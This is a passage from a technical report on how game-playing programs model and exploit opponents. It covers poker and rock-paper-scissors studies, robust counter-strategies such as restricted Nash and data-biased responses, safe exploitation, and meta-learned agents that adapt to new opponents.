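The last three were entrants in computer poker competitions. Both versions played the same way for the first third of each match, so the gain over the remaining hands was 1.5 times the figure in the table.

Ganzfried and Sandholm chose those three because they had done worst in their competitions, and the first two were simpler still, so the results provide little evidence about opponents with smaller weaknesses. The 1,000 hands of observation would also exceed a match of two or three hundred hands against a person. They would fit in a contest like Libratus's, in which each professional played about 30,000 hands. Progress since then seems to have been modest. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) still calls the effectiveness of opponent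 modeling in games with hidden information "quite limited".

### Weaknesses that appear only when someone tests for them

Even 1,000 hands left large gaps in the program's data. Against GUS2 and the opponent that always raised, its win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began exploiting them. The equilibrium strategy had rarely used certain betting sequences, so the program had almost no data on how these opponents would respond to them.

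Ganzfried and Sandholm describe the 1,006th hand against the opponent that always raised. The program had a very weak hand, with nothing better than a ten. It correctly estimated that the opponent could easily have a weak hand too, but it had very few observations of how this opponent responded to a series of raises after the last card. So its prediction came mostly from the prior, in which a player with a weak hand folds. The program raised as a bluff, the opponent kept raising, and the program lost a large amount.

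Vexbot sometimes made the opposite mistake against the equilibrium player. It had no prior to moderate its early estimates, so after its opponent showed a few strong hands, it could predict that the opponent would always have a winning hand. It then folded so often that it no longer saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

People can also stop looking too soon. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, all 30 players went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

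To find this kind of weakness, a player has to do something that may look like a mistake. A poker player might call a bet that is probably not a bluff just to see the cards, and a table tennis player might try heavy underspin before knowing whether the robot can return it. The player can lose chips or points this way, so the test is more worthwhile early in a long series than in the last match.

A player who remembers the result can rely on it for the rest of the series. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program could not, because its memory of the opponent was cleared when the players switched seats after 3,000 hands, and it had to use another 1,000 hands to collect data.

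## Turning a guess about the opponent into a safe counter-strategy

A player who has detected an opponent's habit still has to decide how far to rely on it. Playing the best response to an estimate of the opponent's strategy, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program did, earns the most if the estimate is right, but it can lose heavily if the estimate is wrong or the opponent changes. Researchers have found several ways to keep part of the gain at much lower risk, but most of them exploit the opponent less or more slowly.

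### How badly a best response can fail

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured the danger in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically watched a poker program play 5 million hands, counted how often it chose each action in each situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven.

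The response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 mbb per hand against A60, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750. But the same response lost to all seven of its other opponents, by 305 to 701 mbb per hand. A60 also beat all six responses to other programs, although an approximate equilibrium strategy beat A60 by 93.

Even a small error in the model reduced the winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1399 won 75 mbb per hand from S1239, about 30% less than the response to S1239 did.

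### An opponent who fakes a habit

An estimate that fits an opponent's past play can still mispredict what they do next. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes errors in the model from deliberate deception by the opponent. More data reduces the errors, but a deceptive opponent can keep playing misleadingly for as long as the learner collects data.

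An opponent can even deceive a program without lowering its own average score. Suppose a program throws at random for the first 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors while it counts the opponent's throws, and then plays the best response to its counts. The opponent can throw rock half the time during those rounds and still average 0, because every strategy averages 0 against random throws. When the program starts throwing paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins.

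By then the program has counted about 500 rocks, 250 papers and 250 scissors. It keeps playing paper until another 125 scissors make rock look better, so it loses 125 points. If it had watched for only 100 rounds, it would have lost about 13. The longer this program studies the opponent before exploiting it, the more it can lose to this trap. The opponent has to give up more points to fool a program that starts exploiting early, because it loses 0.25 points per round for as long as it keeps up the habit against constant paper.

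One precaution is to check that the opponent has a habit at all. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) recommends continuing with equilibrium play if the first observations show no clear weakness, and proposes a statistical test for this. The test helps avoid mistaking a chance pattern in a small sample for a habit, but it can't detect an opponent who fakes a habit, because 500 rocks played to deceive look the same as 500 played out of real preference.

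In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed instead to limit how much the player can lose if its model is wrong. The player chooses a number ε and, among the strategies with an exploitability of at most ε, picks the one that earns the most against its model. Johanson and colleagues report that this calculation was infeasible even for games of moderate size, and that nobody had used it in anything larger than rock-paper-scissors.

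### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues found an easier way to compute strategies of this kind, which they called restricted Nash responses. The player chooses a number *p* between 0 and 1 to express its confidence in the model, and then finds the strategy σ that maximizes

*p* × *u*(σ, model) + (1 − *p*) × min *u*(σ, any opponent)

Here *u* is the average payoff. The first term is what σ earns if the model is right, and the second is what it earns against the opponent who counters it best. With *p* = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1 it is the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of facing a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of its hands as before and the other 25% in some unknown way.

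Against the opponent who throws rock half the time, the answer is always one of the three policies from the start of this report:

| Confidence in the model | Policy | Gain per round if the model is right | Greatest average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| *p* from 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *p* above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

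The boundaries come from comparing the weighted totals. Random play scores 0 for every *p*. The middle policy scores *p*/6 − (1 − *p*)/3, which is positive when *p* is above 2/3. Always playing paper scores *p*/4 − (1 − *p*), which is higher than the middle policy's score when *p* is above 8/9. At *p* = 0.8, the middle policy scores 0.067, while always playing paper scores 0, the same as random play.

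A simpler compromise would be to flip a biased coin each round to decide between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. To gain 1/6 per round this way, the player would have to throw paper in two thirds of the rounds and choose at random in the rest, which has an exploitability of 2/3. The restricted Nash response earns the same with half the exploitability. In general, no strategy can earn more against the model than the restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. If one could, it would have a higher weighted total, and the calculation would have produced it instead.

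The method is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that if the model is wrong, the opponent plays the perfect counter. A player with *p* = 0.6 therefore ignores the rock-lover's habit. But if the only realistic alternative is an opponent who throws at random, paper does no worse on average than any other throw, and the player should throw it at any level of confidence.

To apply the method to poker, Johanson and colleagues added an imaginary coin flip to the start of each hand. With probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise it can play as it likes. The player cannot see the result of the flip. Standard methods for computing equilibria can solve this modified game, and the player's half of the solution is the restricted Nash response. Computing each response took less than a day on a single processor.

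They chose *p* separately for each opponent so that the response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand. These were some of the results, in mbb per hand:

| Target of the response | Best response, against target | Best response, worst other result | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, worst other result | Equilibrium strategy, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
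| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |

The limit on losses reduced winnings the most against the weakest opponents. The restricted response won only about a quarter as much as the best response against A60, but almost as much against S1399.

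Averaged over all eight opponents, the seven restricted responses won between 43 and 78 mbb per hand, compared with 56 for the equilibrium strategy. A player who used the same restricted response against everybody would therefore do about as well as with equilibrium play, and would need to know which opponent they were facing to make the large gains.

Professional poker players hedge in a similar way without computing anything. In *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, Galfond describes playing a strong professional who seems to bluff too much in a certain spot. Galfond would normally call half of the bets there, but against this opponent he might call 85% rather than all of them. Holding back limits the damage from a counterattack, as a restricted Nash response does. It also makes the change harder for the opponent to notice and gives Galfond evidence of whether the opponent has adjusted.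 The formula for the restricted Nash response includes neither of these two advantages, because it is based on the assumption that the opponent already knows the player's strategy.

Galfond's rule for how much to hedge is to exploit weaker players ruthlessly, play defensively against stronger ones and compromise with equals. Johanson and colleagues' method leaves that decision to the user, who sets *p*.

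### Confidence that grows with the data

A model that needs 5 million hands is little use against a person, who will never play that many. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested what happens with less data, using a slightly too aggressive poker program that no strategy could beat by more than 28 mbb per hand in the simplified game. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the restricted Nash response both easier to exploit and less profitable. With too little data, the response could do worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the opponent.

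*p* applies to the whole model, even though there is much more evidence for some parts of the model than for others. The player may have seen the opponent's first decision thousands of times but never its reply to a third raise after the last card. Where there were no observations, Johanson and Bowling's model assumed that the opponent would call. The response then exploited this assumed habit as if it were real.

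The source of the hands also mattered. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless for computing a restricted Nash response. The response worked only if the opponent had been playing against a program that never folded and called or raised at random, which forced the opponent into many different situations.

Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets the confidence separately for each situation. One of their rules is

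confidence = *P*max × *n* / (*s* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the player has seen the opponent act in that situation, *P*max is a ceiling, and *s* determines how quickly the confidence grows. If the player has never seen the situation, the confidence is 0 and it prepares for the worst. In the hand where Ganzfried and Sandholm's program made its expensive bluff, a data-biased response would have allowed for the opponent raising again.

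Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so the confidence works just like *p*. Suppose *s* is 25, the ceiling is 1, and the opponent throws rock in half of the observed rounds. The player throws at random for the first 50 rounds, uses the middle policy until round 200, and then always throws paper. With *s* = 1, the value that Johanson and Bowling used in poker, the player would start always throwing paper after eight rounds, which is much too soon because even an ideal learner needs about 51 rounds to detect this habit.

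The parameter *s* also has a precise meaning in terms of priors. A Bayesian player has to choose one prior, which may be a bad one. The data-biased response is instead chosen for the least favorable of all the priors that count for no more than *s* observations in each situation.

In tests with a related rule, which reached the ceiling after ten observations, the responses worked reasonably well with any amount of data. Games that the opponent had played against itself also became useful. When Johanson and Bowling ignored only the situations with no data, and gave full confidence to any they had observed even once, the response still relied on habits that the opponent didn't have.

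The data-biased response makes it safer to start exploiting an opponent early, but it doesn't make the learning much faster. With 100 or 1,000 observed hands, it earned only very slightly more than equilibrium play. It also doesn't recognise when an opponent is faking a habit. The longer the opponent keeps up the habit, the more confident the player becomes, so only the ceiling on that confidence limits the loss.

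### Choosing among counter-strategies prepared in advance

Computing a careful response during a match was also too slow, so *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) computed its responses beforehand. During the match, the program only had to find out which prepared response was earning the most, not estimate the opponent's strategy.

They started with records of 13 programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. From these records, they built an imitation of each program. They also computed a data-biased response to each program, and each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand. They then chose four of the responses, one at a time, always adding the one that most increased total winnings against the imitations, assuming their own program knew which response to use against each.

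During play, the program used a weighted mixture of the four responses. After every hand, it estimated what each would have earned and gave more weight to those with the highest totals, while keeping at least 2% on each. To reduce the effect of luck, it considered what would have happened with every private hand it could have held, not only the one it was dealt, so each hand played could improve the estimates for all four.

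Bard and colleagues first tested the method in 3,000-hand matches against the 13 imitations:

| Player | Average winnings, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 174 |
| One fixed response to combined data | 275 |
| Choice among all 13 responses | 290 |
| Choice among four responses | 293 |

Most of the improvement came from preparation. The fixed response did not adapt to anyone, but it earned 101 mbb per hand more than equilibrium play because it exploited weaknesses common in the data. Choosing among four responses during the match added only another 18 mbb per hand. Having more responses to choose from did not help, probably because the program had to spend time trying out the extra ones.

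The program then played the 2011 competition's entrants on a test server and won an average of 317 mbb per hand. The next-best entrant won 277, and the research group's own entry had come third in the actual competition with 224. None of the prepared responses used data from 2011, but four of the entrants, including Slumbot and Sartre, shared names with 2010 programs, so they may have kept some of their old weaknesses.

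Three thousand hands are still too many for most human matches, but what this program learns amounts to only four running totals, which it could easily save for the next match against the same opponent. Its main limit is that it can only choose from the strategies it already has, like the table tennis robot that had no good skill for heavy underspin.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

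All of these methods accept some possible loss. In a 2015 paper that Jeary and Turrini summarize, Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their own 2011 conjecture that exploitation always requires accepting a possible loss. They showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average, by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

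Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. An opponent's strategy gives gifts if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. The player can then earn more than the value of the game without trying to exploit the opponent.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy averages 0 against random throws. A player who insists on strict safety can therefore never exploit an opponent who favors rock, no matter how many rounds they play.

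Suppose the rules change so that a player who hesitates loses the round. Throwing at random is still an equilibrium strategy, but it now earns a point whenever the opponent hesitates. The safe player keeps an account, which starts at 0, and updates it after every round:

new balance = old balance + *u*(current strategy, opponent's action) − value of the game

The player uses the best response to its model only when the balance is at least as large as that response's exploitability. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy. The balance excludes luck by tracking what the strategy earns on average against the opponent's action, so winning ten rounds by throwing at random adds nothing. If the player gambled with lucky winnings, it would earn less than the value of the game on average, because equally common unlucky runs would leave it with losses that nothing offset.

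An opponent might hesitate in 10% of rounds and otherwise favor rock as before. After 50 rounds, the player has roughly enough evidence of the habit and a balance of about 5. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, which the balance covers, so the player can start doing it. Each rock or hesitation then adds 1 to the balance, and each scissors subtracts 1. If the habit is real, the balance tends to grow, and the chance of it ever falling to 0 is about 1%. If the opponent was faking, it can win five rounds in a row by throwing scissors before the player goes back to random throws. Those wins only recover the five points it lost by hesitating.

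This guarantee slows the player down. If the opponent hesitates in only 1% of rounds, there is a 60% chance that the balance is still 0 after 50 rounds. The player already has good evidence of the habit but has to wait for a gift before using it.

In poker the wait could be much longer. Equilibrium play won 41 mbb per hand from A80, while a full best response to A80 could lose several thousand mbb per hand to a perfect opponent. The player would need to collect gifts for more than 100 hands to cover the risk of one hand of full exploitation. With a restricted response that risks only 100 mbb, two or three hands would be enough, so it makes sense to combine restricted responses with the use of gifts. Over a series of matches, a player who cares about the total score could also use gifts from the first match to exploit the opponent in the second.

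Ganzfried and Sandholm first presented the 2015 paper's methods in 2012, but Bard and colleagues doubted that the methods would scale to large games. The player has to recompute the exploitability of its response as its model of the opponent changes, which takes too long during play. It also needs an exact equilibrium strategy. Hidden cards are another problem, because the player often can't tell how bad an opponent's fold was without seeing the folded cards.

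Jeary and Turrini removed the need for an exact equilibrium. Their version guarantees only that the player will do no worse than the worst case of its own starting strategy, which makes exploitation possible even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A player who starts by throwing rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each can lose at most 0.1 per round on average. Relative to that lower standard, an opponent who favors rock gives away 0.1 per round, enough to cover the risk of playing paper with certainty in one round out of every ten. But the player can take this risk only because it has accepted a possible loss in advance, and a poor starting strategy would make the guarantee nearly worthless.

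Another approach allows a small chance of being wrong. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that keeps a set of strategies likely to include the opponent's real one and exploits the opponent once it has enough observations. Against the rock-lover, the estimated profit from paper takes about 44 rounds to rise two standard errors above zero. This approach works without gifts, but because the set is based on past throws, it offers no protection if the opponent was faking and then changes strategy.

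### Computing responses during play in large games

Even poker with fixed bet sizes has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, which are the situations a player can tell apart when it is their turn to act. Solving the whole game with the standard method would have needed 4.54 petabytes of memory, according to Bard and colleagues. More recent methods therefore search only a few moves ahead from the current position and estimate the value of the rest of the game.

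*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines this kind of search with an opponent model. The paper shows that existing methods for robust responses must be adapted to work with limited search, and it develops a version that works. This version can respond in real time to a previously unseen strategy, so it does not need a separate response prepared for each type of opponent, as Bard and colleagues' method did. The user can control how cautious it is. Against SlumBot, it did better than the best earlier methods.

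*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* also uses search during play. It argues that the traditional guarantee is too strict for complicated games and requires only that exploiting an opponent not make the player more exploitable than it would otherwise be. In tests on popular poker games, its method, OX-Search, won more from opponents than earlier methods did and was harder to exploit.

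A program that searches only part of the game can easily miss habits that appear later. If it assumes sound play beyond that part, it will not look for moves that lead to a mistake the opponent often makes on the final bet. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses this problem, using the same balance between a fixed model and a rational opponent as the restricted Nash response.

Some newer work trains a neural network to adapt, but still tests it on much smaller games. *StratFormer*, from 2026, uses one with 936 information sets, where researchers can compute exactly how much a response gains and how much it risks. In large games, faster search shortens the time it takes to turn a model of the opponent into a careful counter-strategy, but it doesn't reduce the number of hands needed to build the model.

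## Training agents to adapt to new opponents

An agent may learn about an opponent in fewer hands or matches if it has practised doing so. Ordinary self-play doesn't provide this practice because it scores each game separately. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains an agent against many opponents in turn and scores how well it plays after some experience of each one.

Meta-learning trains an agent in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent plays a few matches against one opponent and adapts to it. The outer loop repeats this with many opponents and gradually changes the agent so that it adapts better. When the agent later meets a new opponent, only the inner loop runs. The inner loop changes the agent's weights in one form of meta-learning and only its memory in the other.

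### Adapting with a few weight updates

The first form looks for starting weights from which a few small updates produce a good counter-strategy. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of training opponents.
2. Play a few matches against each of them with the current starting weights.
3. For each opponent, copy the weights and use those matches to update the copy *k* times.
4. Play each opponent again with the updated copy.
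5. Adjust the starting weights so that the updated copies would have earned more, then discard the copies.

The outer loop therefore looks for the starting weights θ that maximize

average over opponents *O* of *u*(θₖ, *O*), where θ₀ = θ and θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ + α ∇*u*(θⱼ, *O*)

*u*(θ, *O*) is the average payoff of weights θ against opponent *O*, ∇*u* is the direction in which changing the weights increases that payoff fastest, and α is the step size. Only θₖ affects the score, so the agent does not have to play well with the starting weights. Against a new opponent, the agent performs steps 2 and 3 and then continues playing with the updated copy.

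Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, tested this method on simulated sumo robots with several legs. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. Each robot played a long series against one opponent, in sets of three matches. After every set, the researchers replaced the opponent with a slightly more experienced version, which had trained for 90 more matches of self-play. The robot had three matches to adapt to each version.

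To prepare for this, the robots trained on pairs of consecutive versions of an opponent. They adapted using matches against one version, and the outer loop scored them against the next, so it rewarded updates that anticipated the opponent's improvement. In training, a robot could play once with its starting weights and again with the updated ones. In a real series it could not play every match twice, so it always used the updated weights and corrected for the difference by counting matches more heavily if the starting policy would probably have played them the same way.

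In most pairings, the win rates of robots trained with meta-learning rose within about 100 matches, even though the opponent kept improving. Robots without meta-learning often did worse as the series went on. In a population of 105 robots that played 1,000 series against one another, those that had learned how to adapt received the highest skill ratings.

A hundred matches is quick for a network that has to control a robot's joints, but it is more than most people play against one opponent. The meta-learned robots did about equally well with three matches per set and with 90, because they always made three updates from the same starting weights. By contrast, robots that continued ordinary training learned to compete with the new opponents when Al-Shedivat and colleagues allowed more than 50 matches per set.

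The method also has two practical limits. The outer loop has to calculate how changing the starting weights would affect later updates, which made training about ten times slower. The updates also depended on frequent rewards, such as those for moving towards the opponent, but in many games the only reward is the final result. The researchers thought the method was unlikely to work if rewards were rare.

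### Generating opponents to practise on

The outer loop can reward adaptation only to the opponents it samples. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore generated training opponents automatically in *L2E*. They trained some to do as well as possible against the agent after it had adapted to them, which exposed weaknesses in how it adapted. They trained others to play well but differently from the opponents already in the pool, measuring the difference by comparing the sequences of situations and actions in their games.

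They tested the agent in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game, and allowed it three weight updates against each opponent. In training, the agent had played 20 hands against each opponent before an update. If the tests used the same number, it adapted in about 60 hands. These were the average payoffs after the updates:

| Opponent | L2E | Meta-learning with random or hand-picked training opponents | Explicit opponent model |
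|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays according to the strength of its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Approximate equilibrium strategy | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Can see both players' cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

The methods in the first two columns are similar but used different training opponents. Without the generated opponents, meta-learning won three times as much from the random player as L2E did but lost to everyone else, including a player that always calls, probably because most of its training opponents resembled the random player. The agent in the last column built a model of its opponent during the test and computed a response to that model, which did not work well with so little data.

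Wu and colleagues also examined the starting policy that their method found for rock-paper-scissors, which threw each move almost equally often. After three updates against an opponent who always threw rock, it threw paper nearly every time. A network trained to imitate exactly random play changed much more slowly.

Two networks can play almost identically and still learn at very different speeds. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors network stores one number for each throw and converts the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. If all three numbers are zero, it throws at random. Against constant rock, three updates with a step size of 0.1 raise its probability of throwing paper from 33% to 37%. A second network that multiplies the numbers by 10 before converting them also starts at random, but its first update changes the numbers being converted 100 times as much and raises the probability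 of paper to 96%. The drawback is that a few unlucky rounds can change this policy just as quickly.

### Remembering earlier matches

The second form of meta-learning doesn't update weights during a series. In *RL²* (2016), the agent is a recurrent network, like OpenAI Five, but its memory carries over between episodes of the same task, such as matches against the same opponent. The memory resets only when the task changes. The network also receives its last reward and a signal when an episode ends, so it can connect what it tried with how well it worked.

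During training, the agent's weights change only once per series, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the objective is the total reward over the series. The agent learns to explore early, without being programmed to, because what it finds out can increase its rewards in the remaining matches.

Suppose an agent can give up 5 points in the first match to test whether an opponent has a certain weakness. A fifth of opponents have it, and knowing about it gains the agent 4 points in every later match. The test gains 0.8 points on average per later match, so it more than makes up for the lost 5 points if the series has at least eight matches. An agent trained on series of three matches would learn not to run the test.

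The choice of score also affects exploration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes scoring an agent on all of its first *k* attempts, which suits a league in which every match counts, from giving it *k* unscored attempts and scoring the next one, which suits practice before a final. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models to do well in the last match of a series. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, the benefit was clearest from the third match onward.

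RL² performed nearly as well as theoretically optimal methods on small problems, but its creators expected very long tasks to need a better memory design. In the sumo experiments, it did no better than an ordinary recurrent network. This is weak evidence against using memory, because both networks kept their memories between matches in training, and the researchers cleared those memories whenever the opponent changed to a new version. The comparison therefore mostly shows that RL²'s extra inputs did not help.

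Stronger evidence that memory can support fast learning comes from AdA, an agent from DeepMind. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks that were not part of its training. Both improved with more attempts, and on most of the tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts. This shows that a network can adapt to new tasks as fast as people do without changing its weights. It does not show that AdA could learn an opponent's habits as quickly, because AdA had to discover how to solve a task, not how a particular rival played.

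By 2026, researchers were applying the idea to competitive series. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes HORIZON, an agent for the programming competition Lux AI Season 3. It uses early matches to explore and later ones to apply what it has learned, and it improved more during a series than comparable recurrent agents did. Some of that improvement may come from learning the map rather than the opponent, because part of HORIZON's design is for locating valuable objects called relics.

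### Transformers that take past matches as input

Most recent agents of this kind use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can take the record of earlier matches as part of its input and learn which parts matter.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer called TAO entirely on recorded matches, with 2,000 against each of five opponents. In 90% of the recordings, the player facing the opponent used a strong counter-strategy to that opponent. One part of TAO learned to summarize how an opponent plays in a way that helped predict its actions in other matches and distinguish it from the other four. A second part learned to imitate the right counter-strategy, given pieces of five matches.

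TAO's weights stay fixed while it plays. It chooses its actions using a record of the last five matches against its current opponent, so every match affects the next. Most self-play agents don't carry information forward in this way. However, TAO's record no longer includes a habit that the opponent last showed six matches ago.

The researchers tested TAO in a simple soccer game and in a three-player game about reaching landmarks. The opponent changed its strategy every 50 matches without any signal. By their measure, TAO needed an average of 3.8 matches in the soccer game and 3.7 in the landmark game to adapt to a strategy it had not trained on. Five competing methods needed between 7 and 29. TAO's averages are far below the 100 matches in the sumo experiments, but these games are simpler and the opponents did not change every few matches.

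The same group's next system, OMIS, adds search. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to use the opponent's past play to choose an action, predict the opponent's action, and estimate how good a position is. Before each move, OMIS simulates every legal action a few steps ahead, using its predictions of this opponent, and compares the results. If no action looks good enough, it ignores the search and plays the transformer's own choice. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, also looks ahead, but it assumes that its opponent will play as it does.

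In three games, OMIS scored higher on average than earlier methods, including the one from the sumo experiments. Even without search, its transformer did better than the earlier memory-based methods in most tests. The methods that updated their weights gave uneven results, because updates based on a few matches are noisy and the opponent kept switching strategies. In the sumo experiments, weight updates had beaten memory, but these results supersede that ranking, at least for opponents who switch between fixed strategies.

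Poker provides a clearer test of how much an agent gains from seeing past play. *AlphaExploitem*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, describes an agent that takes every completed hand against the current opponent as input. One transformer summarizes each hand, and another combines the summaries. In Leduc hold'em, the agent earned about 1 big blind per hand from a set of weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent trained only by self-play. When the researchers hid the past hands from the trained agent, it earned roughly half as much. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from what it had observed about its opponent.

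This makes it better evidence than L2E's 2021 results, which show that the agent did well after a few updates but do not separate its knowledge of the opponent from its general strength as clearly. The two sets of winnings cannot be compared directly because the researchers used different opponents and units.

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), which describes another agent of this type, notes that how well the agent can model an opponent depends largely on how much history fits in its input. A longer input requires a larger model and more computation to train it.

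### Trained agents against 43 rock-paper-scissors programs

Lanctot and colleagues' tournament shows in detail which opponents a trained agent can exploit. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so an agent with a memory can adapt within a match much as RL² adapts over a series. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training. An agent trained against another copy of itself scored only 16 points per match against the tournament's 43 programs, while one trained against those programs scored about 220.

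Lanctot and colleagues then improved the second agent in two ways. They trained it to guess which program it was facing, which added between 11 and 16 points per match. In some of its training matches, they also replaced the program with another learning agent, which looked for weaknesses in its play. They called the resulting method PopRL. Here are its results beside those of some other players:

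| Player | Average points per match | Largest average loss to any program |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla, a language model with no training on the game | 201 | 46 |
| Best method that learned only during play | 165 | 16 |
| Agent trained against a copy of itself | 16 | 9 |

PopRL exploited many of the programs about as well as Greenberg did, and it won slightly more overall than Iocaine Powder. But it narrowly lost its matches against both Greenberg and Iocaine Powder. For each prediction of the opponent's next throw, these two programs also consider what to do if the opponent has anticipated that prediction.

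Training on the programs helped much less when the opponents were new, and the agent earned only 120 to 130 points per match against them. Some simple methods that learned from scratch in each match earned 165 to 178. They kept separate records for each of the nine possible combinations of the two players' last throws. These methods were easier to exploit, and one program beat them by 48 to 91 points per match. They also had 1,000 rounds to learn, and the trained agent might have done better in a short match.

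### New opponents often resemble the old ones

Test opponents that an agent has never met can still closely resemble those it trained on. In TAO's soccer game, two of the five training opponents chased the ball when they did not have it. When they had it, one ran for the goal and the other ran away from TAO. Two of the three new opponents differed from these two only in guarding their goal, rather than chasing the ball, when they did not have it. The third had trained by self-play with the same algorithm as one of the training opponents, but for twice as long.

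The new opponents in the landmark game were similar combinations, so TAO's results show that it can adapt quickly to a new mixture of familiar habits. This is useful because people's strategies overlap too. The results do not show how well it would adapt to a habit unlike any in its training.

Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, OMIS without search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar training opponent, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their actions, and plays the best response to that training opponent.

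Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has trained against only two opponents. The first throws rock half the time, the second throws scissors half the time, and each splits its remaining throws equally between the other two moves. The agent has learned to play paper against the first and rock against the second. It now meets a new opponent who throws paper half the time, rock 30% and scissors 20%. This opponent is more like the first, so the agent plays paper and earns an average of 0.1 points per round. Scissors would earn 0.2, but the agent has never learned to play it. More rounds will not help, because they only make the agent more certain that the new opponent is more like the first.

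OMIS's predictions of its opponents also became less accurate when the opponents were new:

| Game | Correct predictions, training opponents | Correct predictions, new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping from three predators | 60% | 46% |
| Collecting apples | 63% | 56% |
| Cooking with a partner | 80% | 64% |

Jing and colleagues do not consider this decrease significant, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in the first and last games, even though all the opponents came from the same training method. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained a network to predict rock-paper-scissors programs. It correctly predicted 69% of throws in matches between programs it had trained on and 56% in matches between new ones, still far above the 33% expected by chance.

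*AlphaExploitem* reports better results. In Leduc hold'em, the agent's winnings from new opponents rose during training almost exactly as its winnings from familiar ones did, so the drop that Lanctot and colleagues measured in 2023 is not inevitable. The variety of training opponents, which included past versions of the agent and weak players designed by hand, may have helped. In Kuhn poker, however, the average winnings from new opponents hardly rose, although the agent came closer to the best response against individual opponents.

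One remedy is to keep adding training opponents. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, by Jing, Li and colleagues, argues that agents trained against a fixed set of opponents play poorly against unfamiliar ones, and its method continuously generates opponents with different strengths and styles. L2E did something similar on a smaller scale. But varied opponents generated by an algorithm will not necessarily have human habits. A person may stop bluffing after an embarrassing loss, or keep using a favorite serve long after it has stopped working, and neither habit is likely to appear in an opponent trained to win.

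The weak players in *AlphaExploitem* represent common types of human poker player, such as the reckless and the overcautious. The researchers designed these players from expert knowledge rather than records of real people, and gave them fixed strategies. They criticize an earlier poker transformer because its training did not ensure that it encountered humanlike mistakes, but their own agent has not played against people either.

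Some evidence that agents can be trained to adapt comes from cooperation. *CooT* (2025) describes a transformer that adapts to unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooking game. It improved over the first 15 episodes with partners it had not trained with, and the paper reports that it also adapted to people. But opponents, unlike partners, benefit from being hard to predict.

Records of human play could provide part of the missing human examples. Researchers could, for example, train an agent against imitations of some of the 411 students who played rock-paper-scissors against bots, then test it against imitations of the rest. If it exploited the second group within fewer rounds than an agent trained on artificial opponents, the difference would show how much the lack of human examples slows learning.

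### Opponents who learn at the same time

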